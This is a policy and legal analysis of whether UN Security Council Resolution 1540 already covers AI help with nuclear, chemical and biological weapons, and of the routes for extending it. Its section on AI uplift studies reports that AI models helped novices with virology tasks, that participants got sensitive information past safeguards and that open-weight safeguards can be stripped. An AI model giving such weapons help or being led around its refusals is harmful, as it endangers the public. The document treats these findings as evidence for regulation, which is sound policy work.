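# Extending Security Council Resolution 1540 to AI or adopting a separate AI resolution

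## What does Resolution 1540 require, and what does its Committee do?

Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in 2004, legally requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and anyone else acting without a government's authority. The Council wrote it with armed groups and black-market suppliers in mind, before AI systems could explain a laboratory method, find the fault in a failed experiment or design a protein. AI assistance here means help that an AI system gives a person or group in planning, designing, making or using one of these weapons. The Council can extend Resolution 1540 to cover this help or adopt a separate resolution on AI.

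In practice there are four routes, which make progressively more new law:

1. States read the existing text as already covering AI assistance, and nobody changes a word of it.
2. The 1540 Committee, the Council's subsidiary body that follows how states carry out the resolution, issues guidance on AI.
3. The Council adopts a supplementary resolution, which adds to the 1540 framework and leaves the 2004 text standing.
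4. The Council adopts a separate AI resolution with its own legal basis, and with or without its own committee.

How much extending Resolution 1540 to AI would differ from adopting a separate AI resolution depends on what the 2004 text already requires of states and what powers its Committee has.

### The text of 2004

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures after finding a threat to peace. The first line of the preamble to *Resolution 1540 (2004)* identifies the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, a Chapter VII decision binds all UN members. Chatham House, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), stressed that the resolution does not authorise force and that its effect would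 depend largely on whether the new committee and supportive states could get it carried out worldwide.

The core binding obligations are in paragraphs 1 to 3, which use "decides", the verb the Council conventionally reserves for obligations. Most of the later paragraphs use "calls upon" or "recognizes", which usually indicate weaker language.

Paragraph 1 requires governments themselves to refrain from "providing any form of support" to non-State actors that try to obtain, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The Council did not list examples of support or limit it to money or hardware.

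Paragraph 2 is about private conduct. Each state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-State actors who make, acquire, hold, develop, move, hand over or use the weapons. These laws must also catch people who attempt any of this, join in as accomplices, assist or provide finance. The Council added "in particular for terrorist purposes", but this is an emphasis and not a condition, so a trafficker with no politics at all falls under the same prohibition. (Whether the word "assist" takes in help from a machine, or from the company that runs the machine, is far from obvious.)

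Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls, including controls over what the Council called "related materials". It has four parts:

- Under 3(a), states must account for and secure such items while people produce, use, store or transport them. A laboratory has to know what it holds and where.
- Under 3(b), they must maintain physical protection, which in practice means guards, locks and restricted access.
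- Under 3(c), they must run border controls and law enforcement capable of detecting and stopping illicit trafficking and brokering.
- Under 3(d), they must control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the funds and services connected to those shipments. They must check end users and penalise violations.

Most of this is the vocabulary of objects in storerooms and on ships, though "technology" and "services" are in there too.

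The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3, and the Council never defined it, presumably so that one text could bind every state. A country with a large chemical industry and a small island state have the same formal obligation, and each initially decides what would be appropriate and effective for it. A state can therefore add AI to its own laws without waiting for the Council to act, or do nothing about AI.

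Paragraph 4 created the Committee, initially for no more than two years, and called on states to report to it within six months on the steps they had taken or planned.

Under paragraph 5, no obligation in the resolution may conflict with or alter what states have accepted under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. It also may not change the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carry out nuclear and chemical inspections. Any AI rule that the Council adds to Resolution 1540 has to be compatible with these treaties and the two agencies' responsibilities. According to the preamble, preventing proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes, which matters for AI because it has many legitimate scientific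 uses.

Paragraph 6 covers control lists, which identify the goods, software and technology that need a state's permission to be exported or transferred. The Council only recognised that such lists are useful and called on states to develop them "when necessary", without prescribing a list. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Committee neither endorses nor requires any particular list, and each state may adopt the one it considers appropriate.

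In the remaining paragraphs, the Council mostly encouraged states to act. It invited them to help one another, urged them to support the treaties, and called on them to find ways to "work with and inform industry and the public" about their obligations. In paragraph 11 it said it intended to take "further decisions which may be required", so it expected from the beginning that it might have to add to the text.

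Three terms carry definitions in a footnote, which apply "for the purpose of this resolution only".

Resolution 1540 defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver one of these weapons and are "specially designed for such use". An ordinary commercial drone therefore seems to fall outside the definition until someone designs or rebuilds it to deliver such weapons.

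Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity" that carries out activities covered by the resolution without the "lawful authority" of any state. The definition covers more than terrorists. A company, a university department or a lone hobbyist is a non-State actor when no state has lawfully authorised the activity in question.

The footnote defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that either fall under a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or appear on "national control lists". They must also be things that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of these weapons and their means of delivery. Even an item that is extremely useful to a weapons programme falls outside the definition if no treaty, arrangement or national list mentions it. Because national lists differ, the same item can be a related material in one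 country but not in another.

### The Committee and its tools

The 1540 Committee consists of the 15 current members of the Security Council. A Group of Experts, with nine members when fully staffed, does the technical work. Resolution 1977 of 2011, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), placed the group "under the direction and purview of the Committee."

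The Committee bases its work on national reports. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Reporting* call on states to describe what they have done under paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, and to add information on control lists, assistance and other matters as appropriate. By January 2022, 185 states had submitted a first report, according to a UN Security Council (2023) fact sheet. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gave the same figure in its March 2026 briefing *Non-Proliferation* (2026). None of the few remaining states had therefore reported in those four years. Only 124 of the 185 had provided any additional information by the start of 2023, so the other 61 states' accounts of their laws might date from the first years of the resolution.

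The experts use the reports, official websites and other government sources to fill in a matrix for each state, a standard table with a field for each measure that the resolution requires. The Committee enters an "X" where it considers that a state has taken the required steps or has cited a specific law. A question mark means that the reference may be incomplete or not directly relevant, "NA" means that the field does not apply, and a blank means that nobody has supplied or found any information. According to United Nations guidance, an "X" does not necessarily mean that a state has fully met its obligation. The matrix is thus a fairly generous record of the laws on the books. In 2017 the Committee approved a revised version that took account of developments in science and technology. According to a United Nations summary of the Committee's meeting of 21 November 2025, the experts gave a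 presentation on the matrix template, and the meeting also covered preparations for the next major review.

The Committee also matches states that need help with those that offer it. A government that lacks an export-control law, for example, can fill in a template describing the help it wants. The Committee then passes the request to potential providers and posts offers on its website. It acts as a clearing house, and the help itself comes mostly from other states and from bodies such as the IAEA and the OPCW. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) supports this work with regional coordinators, an online course and a trust fund. The fund depends on voluntary contributions, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

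Much of the Committee's other work is outreach. It took part in 26 events in 2025, according to Security Council Report, and 42 states and nine organisations spoke at its open briefing that October. It asks each state to name a point of contact for the resolution, and 157 have done so. It will also visit a state or help it draft a voluntary action plan if the state invites it to.

The Committee can also write guidance. In Resolution 2663 of 2022, the Council encouraged it to develop technical reference guides that states "could take into consideration", and asked it to take note in its work of how non-State actors use rapid advances in science and technology. The second request appears to allow the Committee to discuss AI, but it creates no new duty for states.

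Unlike the Council's sanctions committees, the 1540 Committee does not impose travel bans or asset freezes on individuals. It also does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations. It cannot issue interpretations that bind states. Neither the 2004 text nor the resolutions renewing the mandate give it that power, and the guides are voluntary by their own terms. If the Committee agreed that "technology" includes the parameters of an AI model, governments that disagreed could ignore that reading, though it would carry some persuasive weight, particularly with governments drafting new laws.

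States' obligations have no end date, but the Council must periodically renew the Committee's mandate. It has done so several times, including for ten years in 2011, and it granted short extensions after the pandemic delayed a review. On 30 November 2022, it adopted Resolution 2663, again under Chapter VII, extending the mandate to 30 November 2032 (United Nations, 2022). Although the vote was unanimous, Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as "difficult". Mexico led them as chair, and they began only two weeks before the vote.

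Resolution 2663 also requires the Committee to conduct two comprehensive reviews of how states are implementing Resolution 1540, one before December 2027 and another before the mandate ends. Each review may include recommendations for adjusting the mandate. In December 2025, the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct the 2027 review, so it is already preparing for the next scheduled opportunity to discuss AI.

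### How the Council and the Committee decide

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. The article, quoted in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but in practice an abstention does not count as a veto. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 even though four permanent members abstained. In April 2024, a draft on weapons in outer space won 13 votes but failed because Russia voted against it.

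The Council usually adopts presidential statements by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*. The Council's president reads these texts out on behalf of all members. The Council puts most of its mandatory provisions in resolutions, although it has occasionally used language that sounds binding in statements too.

The Committee makes decisions by a no-objection procedure, in which a circulated proposal passes only if none of the 15 members objects. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which uses the same procedure, gives its members two days to object, or five for assessments of a state's progress. The 1540 Committee adopted its 2026 programme of work this way, and proposals from its Group of Experts also need approval by this procedure.

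Under these rules, non-binding Committee guidance on AI could be harder to adopt than a binding resolution. The Council could adopt a resolution over the opposition of as many as six elected members, whereas any one Committee member could block a guidance note. Permanent members can block either, but they must cast a veto in a public meeting, while they can generally object to a circulated paper in private. Only the first route, in which a state reads the existing text as covering AI and legislates accordingly, needs no other state's agreement, but it does not bind other states.

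### What AI adds to the problem

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, which lets the developer watch for misuse and cut users off. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

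General-purpose models, the sort behind chatbots, handle text, code and often images. Biological design tools are narrower models, trained on biological data, that can propose new proteins or, in some cases, new genomes. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of either, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, leaving hazardous data out of the training set, and limiting who gets access.

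The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the broadest assessment of how such systems can help someone trying to make a weapon. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. The experts concluded that general-purpose models can supply and explain information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and can convey some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only in the lab. In one test they cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution.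 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they lacked definitive evidence of the danger, but Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out.

It is harder to establish whether all this gives people "uplift", the researchers' term for a real increase in what they can accomplish. Two studies from February 2026 reached seemingly opposite results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some could use several leading AI models and others only the ordinary internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the team had scores from experts working without AI, the novices with AI beat the experts. This comparison slightly favors the novices,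 because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the participants were missing much of the help the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that stand in for a demanding virology procedure. They switched off the models' safety filters. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did get further, with a higher number of people completing the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.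 Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

These results are compatible because AI closes gaps in knowledge much faster than gaps in manual skill, equipment and materials. But the laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests, because only nine people finished the sequence and the main comparison could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect. Both studies also used models from mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such studies go out of date quickly as models improve, and both probably understate what a novice could get from a model released since.

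There is even less evidence about people who already have training. The report describes an unsettled debate over whether AI mainly makes capable actors more efficient or turns beginners into capable ones. Coverage of the three kinds of weapon in Resolution 1540 is also uneven. Evaluators have given chemistry less attention than biology, and neither of the two trials covers nuclear weapons. These gaps exist partly because researchers who test AI help with a real weapon risk breaching national security law or the treaties themselves, so most study harmless substitutes.

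Safeguards are most developed on the general-purpose models that large companies host themselves, and less developed on biological design tools. One survey that the report cites found any safeguards on only 3% of 375 such tools. Another rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. When a tool's weights are public, users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

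## Does Resolution 1540 already cover AI help with weapons?

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does not mention software or AI, but it may still cover them. It does not mention centrifuges or gene synthesisers either, and few people would say that it therefore excludes a terrorist group's centrifuge. The Council mostly used general terms, which apply fairly well to people and governments that knowingly help a weapons programme but hardly apply to companies and developers that help one unintentionally.

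Five cases show where the coverage runs out:

- Someone knowingly uses a chatbot to help a group that is planning a chemical attack.
- A company's model gives a plotter the same help, and the company does not know.
- A developer publishes an open-weight model that others can turn to weapons work.
- A firm sells a specialised biological design tool to a customer abroad.
- A state agency supplies a model to an armed group.

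### How lawyers interpret Council resolutions

No treaty sets rules for interpreting resolutions, so lawyers borrow from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under its Articles 31 and 32, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses the negotiating record mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. But a resolution is not a treaty, and two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice set out other factors to consider.

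The International Court of Justice (1971) considered whether Council resolutions on South Africa's occupation of Namibia bound other states, even though the Council had phrased them largely as appeals. It held that the answer depends on the terms of the resolution, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help establish its legal consequences. This is a test of whether a resolution binds, but lawyers also use it to interpret resolutions. The Court found that paragraphs opening with "declares" and "calls upon" were binding, so the verb alone does not determine whether a paragraph binds.

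The Court returned to the interpretation of Council resolutions in its Kosovo opinion, *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010). It held that the rules for interpreting treaties may provide guidance, but that a single body adopts a resolution by vote, and the final text represents the view of the Council as a whole. An interpreter may therefore also need the statements members made at adoption, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states. The Court was cautious about reading unstated conditions into a resolution, noting that when the Council wanted to set conditions for a territory's final status, as it had for Cyprus, it wrote them down. This reasoning weakens the case for an unwritten AI duty in Resolution 1540.

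Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote the standard article on the subject, *The Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions* (1998). He argues that interpretation should give effect to the Council's intention, as expressed in its words and read in light of the circumstances. He warns against relying too much on small differences in wording, because diplomats draft resolutions quickly, under political pressure, and sometimes leave them vague on purpose.

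The 2004 debates cannot show what the Council thought about chatbots, but the resolution's purpose, keeping these weapons from non-State actors, favours a broad reading. So does the International Court of Justice's approach to general words in long-lived treaties. In a 2009 judgment, the Court read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua to include modern tourism. "Technology" is similarly general, and the resolution's obligations have no end date. But a resolution binds states that had no say in drafting it, which is a reason not to read into it duties that were never put to a vote.

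Only the Security Council can interpret a resolution in a way that binds every state, and in practice it does so by adopting another text. The International Court of Justice can interpret a resolution when deciding a dispute or when the Council or the General Assembly requests an advisory opinion, but advisory opinions do not bind states. In the Namibia case, the Court left it to the Council to choose any further measures. The 1540 Committee cannot issue binding interpretations, so governments do most of the interpreting.

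*Unilateral Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions* (Orakhelashvili, 2010) describes how a state can, for political reasons of the day, read a resolution as falling short of or going beyond what the Council's members agreed. A government that reads Resolution 1540 broadly when it writes its own AI law does little harm of this kind, but it does more when it accuses another government of breaching a duty that only the broad reading supports.

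### People and governments that help knowingly

Paragraph 2 already covers a chemist who uses a chatbot to solve production problems for a group that wants to make a nerve agent. It requires states to prohibit any non-State actor from making such a weapon, acting as an accomplice, or acting to "assist or finance" the work. The chemist is a non-State actor because they are an individual acting without any state's lawful authority. The resolution doesn't limit "assist" to a particular tool or medium, so help that comes from a chatbot counts just as help from a textbook or a phone call does. If the plotter works alone, the prohibitions on developing and manufacturing the weapon apply, as does the prohibition on attempts. Prosecuting either person doesn't require an AI-specific reading of the resolution.

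Resolution 1540 leaves a gap in the early stages of a plot. Paragraph 2 does not list planning or preparation, and in many legal systems an attempt begins only when someone goes beyond mere preparation. Someone who questions a chatbot months before anyone buys lab equipment may therefore break no law that the resolution requires. Some states criminalise preparation anyway, but the resolution does not clearly oblige them to.

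A second limit is that paragraph 2 covers only what a "non-State actor" does, and the Council defined this as an individual or entity. A model is presumably neither, so it cannot "assist" anyone in the legal sense, and a prosecutor has to find a person or company behind it. This is easy enough with a chatbot that answers questions, but would be harder with an AI agent that took steps its user had not asked for.

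Paragraph 1 covers the state agency that supplies a model to an armed group. Its broadly worded ban on "providing any form of support" applies whenever the recipient is trying to obtain, make or use one of the weapons. Handing over the weights, paying for access to a hosted model and lending an engineer to adapt one are all forms of support, whether or not any control list mentions AI.

The ban depends on who receives the support, whatever they want it for. Read literally, paragraph 1 forbids giving a translation model to a group that is trying to build a weapon, even if the group only translates leaflets with it. But if the group has made no such attempt when it receives the model, paragraph 1 does not prohibit the supply, however capable the model is. If the group starts a weapons programme a year later, the agency would have to stop any continuing support, but nothing obliges it to have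 foreseen the problem.

The agency might also argue that the group was acting under its authority and was therefore not a non-State actor. But the definition refers to "lawful authority", and a state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot lawfully authorise anyone to make the weapons these treaties ban.

### The company that does not know

Now suppose that the chemist's chatbot belongs to a company with no idea what the chemist is doing. Has the company assisted?

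There is a respectable argument that it has. Paragraph 2 contains no word such as "knowingly" or "intentionally". In Resolution 1373 of 2001, the Council required states to criminalise the "wilful" provision of funds with the intention or knowledge that they would pay for terrorist acts. The Council therefore knew how to write a mental element into a resolution, but left one out three years later. The Court's Kosovo opinion allows an interpreter to consult other resolutions on related matters.

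But a state that punishes only knowing help almost certainly complies with paragraph 2. If unknowing help counted, states would have to prohibit the conduct of every courier, glassware supplier and video site that a plotter happened to use. The Council also told states to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and most national criminal law requires at least knowledge for complicity. "Assist" appears next to "accomplice" and "finance", which in ordinary legal use also suggest knowledge.

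If the company's monitoring flags the chemist's account and the company keeps serving the chemist, it may become liable, because it now has the knowledge that most laws require. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to monitor for misuse, since a company that never looks can avoid liability unless national law treats deliberate blindness as knowledge.

Resolution 1540 does not directly correct this. The Council did not require anyone to test a model before release, filter its answers, check who its users are or report suspicious requests. In paragraph 8(d), it called on states to work with industry and inform companies of their obligations under national law, but that helps only if national law contains such obligations.

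A government that wanted to go further could point to the word "effective", since a law that punishes only companies that knowingly help with weapons, and does not require them to check for such use, may prevent very little AI assistance. But each state initially decides what counts as "appropriate effective", so this argument is more useful to a ministry defending its own bill than to a diplomat criticising another state's.

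### Is a model a "related material"?

The duties in paragraph 3 do not depend on anyone's intentions. Most of them apply only to "related materials", so they cover an AI model only if it counts as technology, could be used for a weapons programme, and falls under a treaty, an arrangement or a national control list.

An AI model can plausibly satisfy the first two conditions. "Technology" is broad, and "could be used" includes items that nobody built for weapons or intends to use for them. The word "design" in the definition nearly describes what a biological design tool does. Most models fail the remaining condition because the relevant treaties and lists don't cover them.

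The treaties provide little basis for covering AI. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, which hardly describes software for proposing proteins. The "arrangements" are more promising. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree on common control lists, such as the Australia Group, in which some 40 countries coordinate controls on chemical and biological items. Its lists cover technology, but define it narrowly as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, in the form of technical data or technical assistance. A general-purpose model is not that kind of information, although one of its answers might be. Nicolini writes in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use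 goods, does not regulate AI algorithms either.

The biological design tool comes closest to an existing control-list entry. In 2021 the United States, in line with an Australia Group decision, began to control software for DNA synthesis and assembly machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A tool sold with such a machine may therefore already be a related material, though a stand-alone model that proposes a protein and returns a file probably is not.

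If the tool is on the list, the seller's government has all the export duties in paragraph 3(d). If it is not, the government may still be able to stop the export under a "catch-all" rule, if it has one. These rules cover unlisted items when the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the buyer wants them for a weapon. Paragraph 3(d) does not clearly require a catch-all, because it applies to "such items", meaning related materials. But the Committee's matrix has fields for catch-all rules and for intangible transfers of technology, such as by email or download, which is modest evidence that the Committee regards such controls as a normal part of implementation.

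This system already covers intangible exports, so licensing officers have to consider files as well as equipment. According to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits transfers for weapons, Resolution 1540 adds legal force, and the Australia Group's lists and guidelines supply the practical detail. The paper also reports that progress in the life sciences and the growth of the biotechnology sector have increased the volume of transfers subject to export controls, particularly transfers of software and technology.

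Resolution 1540 covers open-weight models least. Paragraph 2 applies to transfers, but only of weapons and their means of delivery, and publishing a model for the whole world is hard to describe as assisting a particular plot. Even if a state put AI models on its control list, the usual exemptions would be an obstacle. The Australia Group's technology controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", which means information that people can pass on without restriction. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download arguably puts them in the public domain, and so outside those controls.

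These exemptions come from the lists, not from Resolution 1540 itself, and a state could drop them for AI. They may also be narrower than they look. If a model designs a new toxin variant for a user, that design is unpublished, even if all the model's training data was public. The design could then count as controlled technology in a state whose list covers the toxin, while the model remained free to download. It is unclear how an export authority would learn that a model had produced such a design.

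A state can require a licence before a developer publishes, but after publication there is very little left for the state to account for, secure or protect, as paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b) require.

One reading of paragraph 3 extends it beyond the lists. The paragraph begins by requiring states to take effective measures "to establish domestic controls to prevent the proliferation" of the weapons, "including by establishing appropriate controls over related materials". The word "including" suggests that related materials are only part of a wider duty. If so, a state that hosts a major AI developer might have to establish some effective control over dangerous models, whether or not they are listed. This reading would be the best textual basis for applying the resolution to companies that help unknowingly and to open-weight developers.

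The weakness of this reading is that the Council went on to say "and to this end shall" and listed the four specific duties, which are mostly about related materials. A state that has carried out all four can say it has done what the Council asked. The opening words also don't specify which AI measures, such as testing, licensing or secure storage, would be enough. A state can cite them to present its AI safeguards as a way of implementing Resolution 1540, but they are weak grounds for accusing a state without safeguards of breaching the resolution.

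### What later resolutions add

Since Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council has used language that sounds much closer to AI. In Resolution 1887 (2009), it urged states to "control access to intangible transfers of technology". In the preamble to Resolution 1977 (2011), it added "information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction", which is broader than listed technology. It addressed scientific change in Resolution 2325 (2016), and in Resolution 2663 (2022) it again called on states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" when implementing Resolution 1540.

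These passages are good evidence that the Council never thought proliferation involved only physical goods. They also make it hard to argue that "technology" excludes downloadable material.

It is more difficult to get a duty out of them. A preamble imposes none, and "urges" is weak. "Calls upon" proved binding in the Namibia case, but there the Council had declared a situation illegal and reminded members of their duty to carry out its decisions. In Resolution 2663 it used "decides" to extend the Committee's mandate and "calls upon" for scientific advances, a contrast that probably means something even on Wood's relaxed approach to drafting. States are also to consider these advances "in their implementation" of the 2004 text, which presupposes the existing duties and does not enlarge them. When the Council named areas needing more attention in the same resolution, it chose enforcement,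 finance, securing related materials and export controls, among others, and did not mention AI. (It adopted the resolution on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.)

The later language therefore supports governments that want to add AI to their control lists, but it does not require other governments to do so.

### The American control on model weights

The United States wrote such an entry in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, those whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if the models were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights abroad, re-export them or transfer them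 within a foreign country, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a three-tier system, with the strictness of the controls depending on the destination country.

The control also affected services to some extent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign-owned customers wanted computing power to train a model that the new entry would cover.

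On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department issued a press release announcing that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. People often describe this as the rule's withdrawal. The official in charge also told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release itself counted as a rule under US law. In February 2026 the department sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework, but it took the draft back in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

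Ten months after the announcement, the control still seems to have been formally in place but unenforced, and in practice it never really took effect. The department may have completed the repeal since, so the control's formal status in late 2026 is uncertain.

If it had taken full effect, the weights would have become related materials for the United States, because they are technology, a national list included them, and they could be used to help design a weapon. The definition depends on whether an item is listed and what it could do, not on why the government listed it. It therefore does not matter that the department cited national security and foreign policy in general, or that its tiers sorted countries rather than terrorist groups.

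Paragraph 3(d) would then have required the United States to maintain effective export controls on the weights, check end users and punish violations. The American rule already did much of this, so the United States would mostly have had to keep it in place. Paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b) would have gone further than an export rule by requiring the United States to make sure that developers account for the weights and protect them at home, which in practice means guarding servers against theft.

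The example also shows the limits of relying on lists. The entry covered model weights but not a hosted model's answers, so a foreign user of an American chatbot would have needed no licence. It excluded all open-weight models. It would have bound only the United States unless "national control lists" means any state's list, a reading that would let one government legislate for all the others. A state can also end most of its paragraph 3 duties over an item by deleting the entry, if no treaty or arrangement covers the item.

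Leaving the entry in place but ordering officials to ignore it is harder to defend, because paragraph 3 requires states to "take and enforce" their measures. The US government could reply that it decides which controls are appropriate. But a government that never listed the weights would not have to justify itself at all, so listing them puts a government at a disadvantage.

### Punzi and Nicolini on the resolution's scope

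Two authors have argued that AI falls partly or wholly outside Resolution 1540. Both mix AI in weapons systems, such as autonomous drones, with AI that helps someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Their arguments are easier to judge when the two uses are considered separately.

Punzi (2024) argues more moderately in *New technologies and AI* that an autonomous AI system counts as a "means of delivery" if it is designed to deliver one of these weapons, and that all the provisions then apply. This is right, although the covered item is really the drone or missile with its software, and the argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps in a laboratory.

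Punzi's second and more relevant claim is that dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" because the provisions refer to applications with the specific purpose of proliferation. This looks mistaken, since the words "specially designed" appear only in the definition of means of delivery. The definition of related materials uses "could be used", which is a broad dual-use test. Many dual-use AI tools do fall outside paragraph 3, but that is because no list includes them, and any government can change its list.

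Punzi also writes that later resolutions acknowledge the potential adverse effects of AI. But the operative paragraphs cited from Resolution 2663 refer to rapid advances in science and technology in general, so the link to AI is only an inference, though a fair one. Elsewhere in the paper, Punzi treats generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction in its own right, because it can spread disinformation and destabilise societies. Resolution 1540 is about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it does not cover disinformation.

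Nicolini goes further and concludes that the resolution cannot include AI "without substantial legal amendment". Nicolini argues that AI is not a means of delivery, because it is a general-purpose technology that improves delivery systems but is not one itself. It is not a related material either, because states have always understood that category to mean precursors, toxins and specialised equipment, and have never treated AI systems as covered by the resolution.

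The first half of this argument is persuasive for general-purpose models. The second half does not address the word "technology" in the definition or the Council's later references to intangible transfers. Past practice is a legitimate consideration under the Kosovo opinion, but states' not having listed AI, mostly in years when there was little AI to list, does not show that they are not allowed to. Nicolini also does not test the conclusion against "assist" in paragraph 2 or "any form of support" in paragraph 1, neither of which depends on the definition of related materials.

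Much of the disagreement arises because Nicolini's study, by its own account, concentrates on AI as an independent threat rather than on AI that enhances weapons of mass destruction. Its main case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human control. The drone falls outside Resolution 1540 because it does not carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The episode may well show a need for rules on autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence about whether the resolution covers a novice who asks an AI model for help with a pathogen.

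Nicolini's practical objection applies better to AI. Customs checks, materials accounting and satellite imagery track physical items, while software can cross a border undetected by any of them. Nicolini argues that even a broad interpretation of the resolution would leave states without the tools to control software. That is too strong for a hosted model, because the company can log requests and close accounts, and a government can require it to do so. But once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, it is hard to see how a broader reading of paragraph 3 would help officials control it.

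## How could AI be added to the 1540 system?

Most ways of bringing AI into the 1540 system need no new law from the Security Council. A government can report its own AI rules whenever it likes, and the 1540 Committee can ask about AI in its matrix or write guidance on it. Of the six steps below, only a supplementary resolution could bind every state. The lighter steps should be quicker, but they aren't always, because the Committee has worked slowly in recent years.

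| Step | Who decides | Legal effect on other states | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting of AI measures | Each state | None | Weeks, once a state has something to report |
| AI entries in the matrix | 1540 Committee, if none of its 15 members objects | None | Probably a year or more |
| Technical reference guide on AI | 1540 Committee, under the same rule | None | Nearly three years, going by the first guide |
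| Non-binding guiding principles | 1540 Committee, under the same rule | None | From one year to more than three, going by the Counter-Terrorism Committee |
| Recommendations from the comprehensive review | 1540 Committee; the Council may then endorse them | None until the Council acts | By December 2027 |
| Supplementary resolution | Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | Binding where the Council so decides | Weeks of formal negotiation, after a wait that nobody can predict |

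The times are rough estimates, except for the review, which has a deadline.

### What states have said about AI

AI has come up in the Council's 1540 meetings since at least 2023, when the United Arab Emirates, then an elected member, warned that non-State actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The UAE ambassador called on governments and technology companies to develop safeguards and monitoring together, and urged the Council to "stay ahead of this curve", according to the text published by the UAE Mission to the UN.

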